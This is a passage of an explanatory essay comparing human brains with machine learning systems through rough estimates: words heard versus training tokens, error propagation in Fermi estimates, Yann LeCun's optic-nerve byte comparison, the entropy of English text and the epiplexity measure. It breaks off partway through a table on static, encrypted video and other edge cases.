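# Back-of-envelope comparisons between human brains and machine learning systems

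## What these comparisons are and how errors build up in them

A child may have heard about 100 million words by the age of 13. A frontier language model, one of the most capable of its day, is trained on tens of trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

In debates about AI, writers often compare a rough number for the human brain with a rough number for a machine learning system, and conclude from the ratio that human-level AI is near, far off or impossible by present methods. The quantities compared include words, bytes of sensory data, hours of practice, connections between neurons, operations per second and units of energy.

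Most of the figures are Fermi estimates, which are rough values calculated by multiplying and dividing a few guessed or looked-up quantities. They are named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. At the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, he dropped scraps of paper as the blast passed and used the distance they travelled to estimate the bomb's strength at 10 kilotons of TNT. Physicists later accepted a value of about 21 kilotons. An error of a factor of two is very good for such a crude method, but Fermi knew the physics that connects a blast to the movement of air, and nobody has a comparable theory connecting a count of words or synapses to intelligence.

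### The form of the argument

Every comparison of this kind has five parts:

1. a quantity for the brain, or for the person;
2. a quantity for the machine;
3. the ratio between them;
4. a bridging premise, which is the assumption that carries the argument from the ratio to a claim about AI;
5. the conclusion.

In a comparison of words, the human figure might be 100 million by age 13, which comes from *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a paper on small language models. For the machine, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a nominal rate of 1.3 tokens to a word, which makes that about 25 trillion words and the ratio about 250,000. The bridging premise might be that a learner which needs more text to reach the same command of language has a poorer way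 of learning. The conclusion would then be that present methods lack something that children have. Writers most easily leave out the premise, because the ratio seems to support the conclusion without it.

### Terms and units

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and a ratio of 250,000 is about 5.4 orders of magnitude.

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next token in a body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Running the model means using it afterwards, usually with the parameters fixed.

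In the brain, cells called neurons send each other brief electrical impulses called spikes. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron influences another. Experience changes the strength of synapses, so people often compare them with parameters.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Totals are given in FLOP and rates in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, and the two abbreviations are easy to confuse. DeepSeek's larger model, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a copy that produces 50 tokens a second needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Dividing the training total by the running rate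 gives a length of time, not a ratio.

### Three uses of the ratio

People draw three sorts of conclusion from such ratios. Some use them to predict when human-level AI will arrive, as Ajeya Cotra did in Bio Anchors, her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*). Others argue that present methods lack something. *The data black hole at the center of AI* bases this argument on a gap in training data, which it puts at close to a million-fold. A third group argues that present hardware is sufficient, usually citing an estimate like Carlsmith's in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

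These uses differ in how much precision they need. If a forecaster expects the computing power available for training to double every year, a tenfold error in the estimated requirement moves the forecast date by a little over three years, because a tenfold increase takes between three and four doublings. The claim that children need much less text than language models requires far less precision, since it holds whether the ratio is ten thousand or a million.

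### Where a comparison can fail

The brain quantity may be poorly known. Researchers can use a microphone to record the words a child hears, yet estimates of the total by the age of five still differ widely. The three studies cited in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) give ranges of 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million words, the widest of which spans a factor of ten.

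Engineers can count tokens and parameters exactly, but the units vary from model to model. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the report's comparison. That difference of at least 20 percent matters little next to a ratio of 250,000. The choice between total and active parameters matters more, since it changes the "size" of DeepSeek's larger model by a factor of 33.

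Some errors are plain arithmetic. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* puts the data gap between children and conventional language models at three to four orders of magnitude, but the figures it uses as an illustration, 100 million words for the child and 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, are more than five orders of magnitude apart. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) puts the gap at roughly three orders of magnitude for a model that trains on trillions of tokens. With 100 million words for the child, the gap is already nearly four orders of magnitude at one trillion tokens and more than five at 30 trillion. *Reading Without a Reader* correctly gives three to four orders of magnitude for a small model that saw about 300 billion tokens. The same figure would be about two orders of magnitude too low for a frontier model of 2026.

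The bridging premise can fail even where all the numbers are correct. *The data black hole at the center of AI* discusses an argument that starts from 100 trillion synapses in the brain and about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. The ratio is 20, and from it one might infer that models need only one or two more orders of magnitude in size to learn from as little data as people do. This works only if a synapse does about the same job as a parameter. Counting the synapses more carefully would not help to establish that. (The essay rejects the argument too, for a different reason: by its reading of the published scaling laws, even an unlimited number of parameters would cut the data requirement only about tenfold.)

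Finally, the conclusion may go further than the premise allows. The same essay argues that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do, but it does not conclude that AI will fail at office work. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can pay off. Carlsmith similarly warns that even if his best guesses about hardware are right, AI systems as capable as the brain need not arrive soon, because creating and training them is a substantial further problem.

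### How errors combine

A Fermi estimate is a product of several uncertain inputs. The result is often still useful because inputs that are too high partly offset others that are too low.

An estimate might multiply five inputs, each wrong by exactly a factor of 2 and equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others. In 20 of the 32 equally likely combinations, the errors mostly cancel and the product is off by a factor of 2. In 10 it is off by a factor of 8. In the other 2, all five errors point the same way and the product is off by a factor of 32.

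The general rule uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A factor of 2 is 0.30 orders of magnitude, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. When errors are independent their squares add, so the typical error of the product is

√(0.30² + 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.30² + 0.30²) = 0.30 × √5 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude,

which is a factor of about 4.7. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the true value lies within a factor of 4.7 of the estimate about two times in three, and within a factor of 22 about 19 times in 20. When all five errors point the same way, they add in full: 5 × 0.30 ≈ 1.5 orders of magnitude, or the factor of 32 again.

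So a good deal depends on independence. Weisstein, in *Error Propagation*, gives the standard formula for the product x of two quantities u and v with small errors:

(s_x/x)² = (s_u/u)² + (s_v/v)² + 2s_uv/(uv)

Here s_x, s_u and s_v are the typical errors of the three quantities, and s_uv is the covariance, which measures how much the errors in u and v vary together. The last term is zero when the errors are independent, but when they tend to share a direction it is positive and increases the total. The same happens with large errors on the logarithmic scale. For five inputs, each typically off by a factor of 2, the effect is as follows:

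| Correlation between any two errors | Typical error in orders of magnitude | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.67 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 15 |
| 1 (all move together) | 1.51 | 32 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.2 nearly doubles the factor. Correlated errors are common because one person, with one picture of the subject, usually chooses all the inputs. For example, someone might estimate the number of car dealerships in the United States by assuming that 300 million people each buy a car every five years, that each sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, that a salesperson works 2,000 hours a year and that a dealership employs ten of them. This gives 60 million sales, 120 million hours, 60,000 salespeople and 6,000 dealerships. The real number of dealerships is about 60,000. A sale takes more like four to six hours, a dealership has more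 like three to five salespeople, and the staff do not spend every paid hour with a buyer. Each of these corrections raises the estimate. Someone who rarely visits dealerships will tend to picture a large, busy one, which distorts several inputs together.

Errors can also cancel in a ratio when they affect both sides equally. If a writer uses the same wrong rate to convert the child's words and the model's words into tokens, the ratio between the two counts doesn't change.

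Under this rule, one very uncertain input can dominate the error. If four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 2 and a fifth by a factor of 100, the typical error of the product is a factor of about 123. Knowing the four better inputs perfectly would reduce it only to 100. It is therefore more useful to work on the worst input, though in a long calculation with many careful steps, it can be hard to see that one step contributes nearly all the uncertainty.

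Knowing the typical error is not always enough, because some conclusions depend on the extremes. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) illustrates this with a toy calculation about intelligent life in the galaxy. It multiplies nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. If every factor is set to its middle value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 inhabited systems, and the probability that it holds none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The middle values were reasonable guesses, but it was a mistake to treat them as certain. Sandberg and colleagues add that calling the result an order-of-magnitude estimate does not fix this,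 because the real uncertainty may span more than one order of magnitude.

The same caution applies to any comparison that depends on a threshold, such as whether existing computers are fast enough to match a brain. The important quantity is how much of the plausible range lies on each side of the threshold, and a single best guess leaves that out.

### Inputs that are wrong in kind

The rule for combining errors assumes that each input estimates the right quantity. If an input measures something else, it has no typical error to put under the square root, and the other inputs cannot compensate for it.

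*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) notes that training a large language model takes energy on the scale of gigawatt-hours, while a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour per day, and describes the brain's figure as a million times smaller even after allowing for the difference in training time. A gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours, but the training figure is a total and the brain figure is a daily rate, so dividing one by the other gives a million days. A more precise measurement of the brain's power would not have revealed this error. A like-for-like comparison requires choosing a period for the brain. At about 0.5 kilowatt-hours a day, a brain uses some 3,300 kilowatt-hours in 18 years. One gigawatt-hour is only about 300 times that amount, and a training run of 50 gigawatt-hours would use about 15,000 times as much.

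*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on estimating the risk of rare disasters, points out that a risk assessment gives a probability only on the condition that its main argument is correct, and that the argument may contain an error of theory, modelling or calculation. The same reasoning applies to Fermi estimates. Suppose a calculation has a 95 percent chance of being right to within a factor of 22 if all its inputs are of the proper kind, and there is a 30 percent chance that one of them is not. The calculation then justifies only 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67 percent, confidence that the estimate is within that range. If an input is of the wrong kind, the estimate could still be close to the truth, but only by luck.

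### Five questions to ask of a comparison

Each of the following questions tests a different weakness, and the comparison of words and tokens can serve as a trial.

1. **Does the arithmetic hold?** It does for the figures above: 33 trillion tokens, at 1.3 tokens to a word and 100 million words for the child, give a ratio of about 250,000.

2. **How far does the answer move when each input moves over its plausible range?** *Reading Without a Reader* allows 50 to 200 million words for the child, which moves the ratio between about 500,000 and 130,000. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, use wider ranges: 10⁷ to 10⁸ words for children in early development and often 10¹² to 10¹³ for models. The ratio could then be anything from ten thousand to a million. If a calculation needs a single value, the textbook chapter *Units and Measurement* recommends the geometric mean, the square root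 of the product of the two bounds, which here is 100,000.

3. **Do both sides use the same unit?** Tokens and words need a conversion, and repetition needs a decision. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, has had to settle both. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set a corpus limit of 100 million words, but a model may go through the corpus up to ten times and so see a billion. They also adjust the word counts of Dutch and Chinese, because languages need different amounts of text to express the same content. A shared label is no guarantee either, as when the computer scientist Yann LeCun compares the bytes that pass through a child's optic nerve with the bytes in a text corpus.

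4. **What is the bridging premise?** Written out, it is that the difference in text reflects a difference in the method of learning. *Reading Without a Reader* declines to assume this and treats its own comparison as illustrative, because children also see, act and take part in conversation, while the model had only adult written text.

5. **Would the conclusion change if the ratio did?** That children learn to speak from far less language than a frontier model reads is true at both ends of the range. A forecast that took the ratio as the improvement still needed would not be so stable. If the data efficiency of models doubled every year, a gap of ten thousand would close in about 13 years and a gap of a million in about 20.

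## Data through the optic nerve compared with text corpora

Since at least January 2024, Yann LeCun has used talks and interviews to compare the amount of data a young child takes in through sight with the amount of text a language model is trained on, both measured in bytes. LeCun received the Turing Award in 2018 and led AI research at Meta for 12 years before founding AMI Labs, which builds AI systems to learn from sensory data. The ratio in his comparison has fallen by a factor of 45 since the first version, but he still concludes that text alone will not produce human-level AI.

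### LeCun's figures from 2024 to 2026

The earliest dated version comes from a lecture at the University of Washington. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, starts from 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes per second, and from the 16,000 hours that a child has spent awake by the age of four:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes/s × 16,000 h × 3,600 s/h ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is a little over one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes). LeCun assumes the language model is trained on 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The ratio is 57.6, which he rounds down to 50. At Harvard two months later, he showed the same figures and added that the child overtakes the model within 300 hours. That is correct on these inputs, since 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 20 megabytes per second take 278 hours.

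At a seminar in September 2025, LeCun cut the rate per fibre to about 1 byte per second and enlarged the text corpus (*SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun 2025). He used the same inputs at Brown University in April 2026 (*World Models*, LeCun 2026).

| Input | 2024 | 2025 and 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million | none |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 | ÷ 10 |
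| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 | none |
| **Child's total in bytes** | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ | ÷ 10 |
| Tokens | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ | × 3 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | × 1.5 |
| **Model's total in bytes** | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ | × 4.5 |
| **Ratio** | 57.6 | 1.3 | ÷ 45 |

The later slides still include the claim that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. With the new inputs this is true, but the child's total is only 28 percent larger. The child now needs 12,500 waking hours to match the model, which takes until shortly after the third birthday. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have seen slightly more data than the four-year-old.

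LeCun's spoken estimates also vary. In March 2024, he said the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes per second, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him on another occasion as saying "about one megabyte per second, give or take". Over 16,000 hours, one megabyte per second comes to 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which he rounds up to 10¹⁴.

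Elsewhere in the 2024 slides, LeCun says language models are usually trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. With that corpus, the ratio would have been about 290 to 580.

The 2025 slide contains an arithmetic error that does not affect the ratio. It gives 450,000 years as the time a person would need to read the corpus at 12 hours a day, but at LeCun's reading speed of 250 words a minute, it would take about 300,000 years. The 450,000 figure would be right for 8 hours a day. The 2026 slide correctly gives 400,000 years at 9 hours a day.

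### How well each input is known

The rate per fibre changed most between the two versions, and it is also the hardest input to measure. The fibres of the optic nerve belong to retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that send the eye's signals to the brain. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded the spikes of these cells in guinea pig retinas. They projected films of natural scenes onto the tissue, with motion that imitated eye movements, moving objects and the animal's own movement. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds and ran 60 to 100 times. They measured the total variation in each cell's spike pattern and subtracted the variation between repeats of the same film, which is noise. The remainder averaged 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on the type of cell.

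To get from single cells to a whole nerve, Koch and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres.
2. About 6 percent of them belong to the fastest type of cell, at 13 bits per second. These 6,000 fibres carry some 78,000 bits per second.
3. For four other types, the team estimated the number of cells from the area each cell covers and its overlap with its neighbours.
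4. The remaining 30 percent of fibres belong to types the team had not identified. It assigned them 9 bits per second, the average for 18 unclassified cells.
5. The sum is 875,000 bits per second, or 8.75 per fibre.

A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, ten times as many as a guinea pig's, so Koch and colleagues estimate that one human eye sends nearly 10 million bits per second. They compare this to an Ethernet connection. The estimate is not based on recordings from a human eye. It also treats every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells carry some of the same information, so the true total is probably lower. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the figure as a sense of scale.

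A rate of 8.75 bits per second is about 1.1 bytes per second, so LeCun's later figure agrees with this work. His earlier figure, from 2024, was 10 bytes, or 80 bits, which is about nine times too high. It is also about twice what the busiest cells in the study could have carried at their firing rates, even without noise. It would be nearly right in bits instead of bytes, though that does not prove he confused the units. The slides give no source for either figure.

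Other recordings gave rates both above and below the guinea pig result. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* reports a median of 7.5 bits per second per cell in awake mice and 6.2 in retinas removed from the body. The review *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites one study with averages of 21 and 13 bits per second for two groups of guinea pig cells, and another with only 2 to 3 for rabbit cells that responded to flashing spots. The measured averages span a factor of about ten, and all are far below 80.

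The fibre count is much less of a problem. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives about 1 million fibres per optic nerve, which matches LeCun's 2 million for the pair.

The two eyes see much of the same scene, so the second nerve adds less than the first. An appendix to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reworks LeCun's 2024 calculation and counts the pair as 1.2 eyes. This figure is a judgement, and the post cites no measurement for it. The right number must lie between 1 and 2, so an error here cannot change the result much. The appendix makes no similar deduction for repeated passages in a text corpus.

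LeCun's 16,000 waking hours average 11 hours a day, which is reasonable for a count that begins at birth. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a reader's check of his claims, uses 16 hours a day, which suits an adult better and would raise the child's total by 46 percent.

For text, the LessWrong appendix lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. LeCun's current figure of 30 trillion is within that range. The number of bytes per token depends partly on convention. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 tokens, and a model with a larger vocabulary needs three. A token stored as English characters takes about four bytes.

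LeCun also counts only vision for the child and only text for the model. In a comment on the LessWrong post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that frontier models train on images too, and guesses that these would add a lot of bytes.

### The ratio after each correction

The LessWrong appendix extends the comparison from age 4 to age 12 and assumes 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds by then, or nearly 13 hours a day. The table below applies the appendix's corrections one after another, largest first, and adds LeCun's own change from 2 to 3 bytes per token. It measures all text by storage size.

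| Correction | Effect on ratio | Ratio at age 4 | Ratio at age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 inputs | | 57.6 | 200 |
| Rate per fibre: 10 bytes to 10 bits per second | ÷ 8 | 7.2 | 25 |
| Corpus: 10 to 40 trillion tokens | ÷ 4 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| Overlap: 2 eyes to 1.2 | ÷ 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Storage: 2 to 3 bytes per token | ÷ 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The appendix does not make the correction in the last row. For raw storage it gives a ratio of about 4 at age 12, which agrees with the 3.8 here. Its best guess is higher, roughly 15, because it measures the text by information content instead of storage. Two of its other storage figures for age 12 are slightly off: 170 for LeCun's original inputs and 43 after enlarging the corpus. Both use a visual total of 3.45 petabytes, three times the total for a four-year-old, but the appendix's own table uses the longer waking time and gives 4 petabytes,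 which is 16 percent more. With 4 petabytes the ratios are 200 and 50.

LeCun had already made the two largest corrections himself, at least partly, by September 2025. The post is based on his 2024 slides, so it addresses a version of the comparison he no longer uses.

The choice of age matters nearly as much as the size of the corpus, since raising it from four years to 12 multiplies the ratio by 3.5. The argument doesn't determine the age at which to stop counting, so neither choice is an error. The number of waking hours could change the ratio by a factor of 1.5 at most, and the number of fibres hardly affects it.

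The rate per fibre is still the weakest input, even after correction. Recorded rates range from 2 to 21 bits per second, which puts the last ratio between 0.14 and 1.5 for a four-year-old and between 0.5 and 5 for a 12-year-old. Better figures for the other inputs would do little to narrow these ranges. The evidence does not show whether a four-year-old or the model has received more bytes.

### Counting at a different point in the visual system

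All these versions measure data at the optic nerve. In *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on*, Jose Miguel Cruz y Celis started earlier in the visual pathway, at the photoreceptors, the retinal cells that respond to light. He multiplied 130 million cells by 10 signals per second, at one bit each, to get 162.5 megabytes per second. Over 30 years, without subtracting time for sleep, this comes to about 150 petabytes, which he presented as a high estimate.

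Commenters replied that people can learn only from data that reaches the brain, and that the eye discards most of its input first. They estimated that the optic nerve carries 1 to 10 million bits per second. Cruz y Celis repeated the calculation using 10 million bits per second and excluding sleep, and got about 0.8 petabytes, an almost 200-fold reduction. Counting data at the optic nerve accounted for a factor of 130, and excluding sleep accounted for the rest.

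*The restless brain* gives rough rates for three stages of the same pathway. About 10¹⁰ bits per second arrive at the retina, 10⁶ leave it, and 10⁴ reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. The next table multiplies each rate by LeCun's 16,000 hours and divides the result by his current text corpus of 9 × 10¹³ bytes.

| Counting point | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Ratio to text |
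|---|---|---|---|
| Light arriving at the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 800 |
| Photoreceptors (Cruz y Celis) | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 9.4 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| One optic nerve (Koch and colleagues) | 8.75 × 10⁶ | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 0.7 |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10⁶ | 7.2 × 10¹² | 0.08 |
| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10⁴ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0008 |

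The ratio changes by six orders of magnitude between the first row and the last, far more than any correction to the inputs changed it. Even the two estimates of the eye's output differ by a factor of nine. The optic nerve is a sensible place to count because it carries everything the brain receives from the eyes and researchers have measured the signals in its fibres. The choice still needs to be justified, and it is easy to forget where the count was made. On the Lex Friedman Podcast, LeCun described his 10¹⁵ bytes as the amount that had reached the child's visual cortex, although he had calculated it from the optic nerve. According to the estimates in *The restless brain*, only about a hundredth of what leaves the eye reaches the visual cortex.

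### LeCun's premise and what he builds on it

In the 2024 interview, LeCun inferred from the ratio that people get most of their knowledge by observing and interacting with the physical world, and less through language. This inference depends on the premise that a source supplying more bytes also supplies more of what a learner knows. Under that premise, a ratio of 57.6 makes text look like a minor source, but a ratio of 1.3 would give text and vision about equal weight.

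Yet the heading on the 2025 slide is "Our world model needs to be trained from sensory inputs", and the one from 2026 is "Why Human-Level AI Requires Real-World Data". This conclusion must therefore rest on the claim that visual data contains knowledge about the physical world that text lacks. LeCun made this argument at a conference in Paris in 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, and again put the two totals at about equal. He argued that video is redundant but rich in information about how the world works, and that children learn about gravity and motion from it without any labels. He may well be right, but the byte counts are not evidence for or against this view.

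The newer ratio supports the more modest claim that a child receives roughly as much raw data in four years, through the eyes alone, as a large text corpus contains. Vision is therefore a very large source of data that a model trained only on text does not use, even if the estimate is ten times too high.

LeCun proposes building world models, systems that predict how a situation will change after a given action. A program could then plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, can predict the outcome of their actions. His preferred design predicts an abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel of a video, since much of the detail is unpredictable. AMI Labs is developing this approach and has raised over $1 billion in seed funding, according to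 The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). In his Brown slides, LeCun advises researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models.

Cruz y Celis, whose ratio also favoured the human side, argued that people take in so much sensory data that it is unfair to say the brain learns from less data than a language model does. His argument assumes that all sensory bytes count as training data for the skills in question. LeCun's argument does not need this assumption, and a reader could accept either conclusion and reject the other.

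V-JEPA 2, a video model of the kind LeCun favours, appears in his own slides and is a useful test of the idea that the volume of visual data is what matters. It was trained on 1 million hours of video, about 62 times the waking hours of a four-year-old. LeCun credits the V-JEPA models with "some level of common sense", much less than he credits to the child. The child also moves, touches things and sees the results, and may have a better way of learning. People blind from birth learn about the world without any of this visual data, which is another difficulty for the argument from volume.

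## Storage size, entropy and usable information

The LessWrong appendix gives two ratios for a 12-year-old, about 4 by storage size and about 15 by "information content". Both compare the same child with the same text corpus and differ only in the unit. "Data" and "information" can refer to at least five quantities, and a ratio is hard to interpret unless both sides use the same one.

### Five meanings of "data"

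Suppose a sensor checks once a second whether a lamp is on and sends the result through a wire to a computer, which writes it to a file.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage size | The number of bits a recording takes up in a given format | The computer writes each answer as an 8-bit character: 8 bits per second |
| Channel capacity | The highest rate at which a channel can reliably carry information, whatever the source | The wire can carry ten error-free on-off signals a second: 10 bits per second |
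| Information rate | The average amount by which the signal reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the source, per second | The lamp is on or off at random each second, with equal chances: 1 bit per second if the sensor is always right, 0.5 if it is wrong 11 percent of the time |
| Entropy | The smallest average number of bits that can encode the source, given everything that came before | The lamp changes state in only 11 percent of seconds: 0.5 bits per second. If it blinks in a known cycle: 0 |
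| Usable information | What a learner with limited computation can extract from the data and use for a task | An observer of the lamp that changes in 11 percent of seconds can learn that percentage, which takes about 7 bits to state, however long the recording |

The two values of 0.5 have different causes. The faulty sensor's signal still varies by a full bit per second, but half of that variation is error. When the lamp seldom changes, the sensor's readings are always correct, but most of them only confirm what the receiver expected.

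The optic nerve's capacity is about ten times its information rate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply a million fibres by 50 spikes per second under strong stimulation and 2 bits per spike to get a maximum capacity of 100 million bits per second. Koch and colleagues estimate the information rate for natural scenes at 10 million bits per second.

LeCun's current comparison, which gives a ratio of 1.3, mixes two of the five quantities. His one byte per second per fibre is close to the measured information rate, but his three bytes per token are a storage size.

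### The entropy of English text

A 16-bit token represents about 4 characters of English. Most of those bits are unnecessary, because a reader can often guess what comes next. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the size of this effect in 1951. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would need log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. According to *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014), tables of letter frequencies reduced this to 4.03 bits, letter pairs to 3.32 and three-letter sequences to 3.1.

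For longer sequences, Shannon used people instead of tables, since anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows a lot about its statistics. He showed a volunteer part of a text, asked for the next letter and counted the guesses. A letter that the volunteer guesses correctly on the first try adds little information. With 100 letters of context, he estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) compares this with later estimates from gambling games and compression, which range from 1.25 to 1.77 bits per letter.

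A language model can replace the volunteer. It assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and an efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for the token that follows. That is 1 bit if the probability was one half and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 925 stories from Reddit and found an average of 3.7 bits per token. At 3 to 4 characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's result.

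Compression programs give similar figures. *ts_zip*, which uses a small language model, reduces a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 135 million, or 1.08 bits per byte, compared with 1.71 for the conventional program xz. But unpacking the *ts_zip* file requires the model, whose 169 million parameters take up 8 bits each. Together they take up about 304 million bytes, more than the 213 million for xz. Tsai (2026), in *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling*, reports compression to about 18 percent of the original size, or 1.4 bits per byte, counting the model.

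The entropy also depends on how much earlier text the encoder can use. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the models' results were within Shannon's bounds, but bits per character were still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. In poetry, bits per character seemed to level off. A whole training corpus also contains many near-copies of the same passages, so its entropy per character is probably even lower.

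For a rough comparison, 1 bit of entropy per character is good enough. A token then has 4 bits of entropy, a quarter of its storage size, so a corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes of storage but has 20 terabytes of entropy.

### Epiplexity

Entropy measures how unpredictable data is, so random noise has higher entropy than any book of the same length, although there is nothing in it to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate measure of what a learner can learn from data, called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

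The definition starts from some data X and a limit T on computing time. It considers every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data within that limit. Each program offers a description of the data in two parts: the program itself, which is |P| bits long, and the data encoded with the program's help. The best program P* is the one that makes the total as short as possible on average:

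|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E stands for the average over the data that the source might produce. The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of the shortest total:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The model and the compressed file of *ts_zip* form a two-part description of this sort, though not the shortest one. An invented example with a million bits of data shows how the choice works:

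| Program | Length of program | Encoded data | Total | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses: every bit equally likely | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | yes |
| Common patterns | 50,000 | 600,000 | 650,000 | yes |
| Common patterns and many stored passages | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 | yes |
| Simulation of the source | 80,000 | 500,000 | 580,000 | no |

Among the programs that are fast enough, the one with common patterns gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000. A learner with more computing time could use the simulation, for which the same data would have an epiplexity of 80,000 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 500,000. Shannon's theory doesn't capture this difference, because it sets no limit on the observer's computation.

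Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and record the loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data using the network. The area between the loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. This area is small for pure noise, because the curve never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because it falls almost at once. A more rigorous method usually gives values several times smaller but ranks datasets in much the same order.

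One experiment trained a neural network on cellular automata, rows of cells that a short fixed rule updates step by step. The network soon learned to predict rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, but made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. On rule 54, its loss kept falling slowly during training, and only this rule had high epiplexity. All three rules are about equally short, so the length of the rule that generates data is a poor guide to how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from it.

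The definition does not mention a task. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in, which may or may not help with a particular task. A learner might absorb a lot from chess records and still be no better at forecasting rain. Epiplexity therefore covers only part of what the table calls usable information.

### Static, encrypted video, a repeated film and a proof

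The five quantities differ most clearly in unusual cases. High-definition video streams at about 5 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024), so a two-hour film takes up about 36 billion bits.

| Case | Storage size in bits | Entropy in bits, with unlimited computation | What a limited learner can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television static, in a file as large as the film | 36 billion | 36 billion | Almost nothing |
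| The film, encrypted with an unknown 256-bit key | 36 billion | At most 256 more than the film | Almost nothing |
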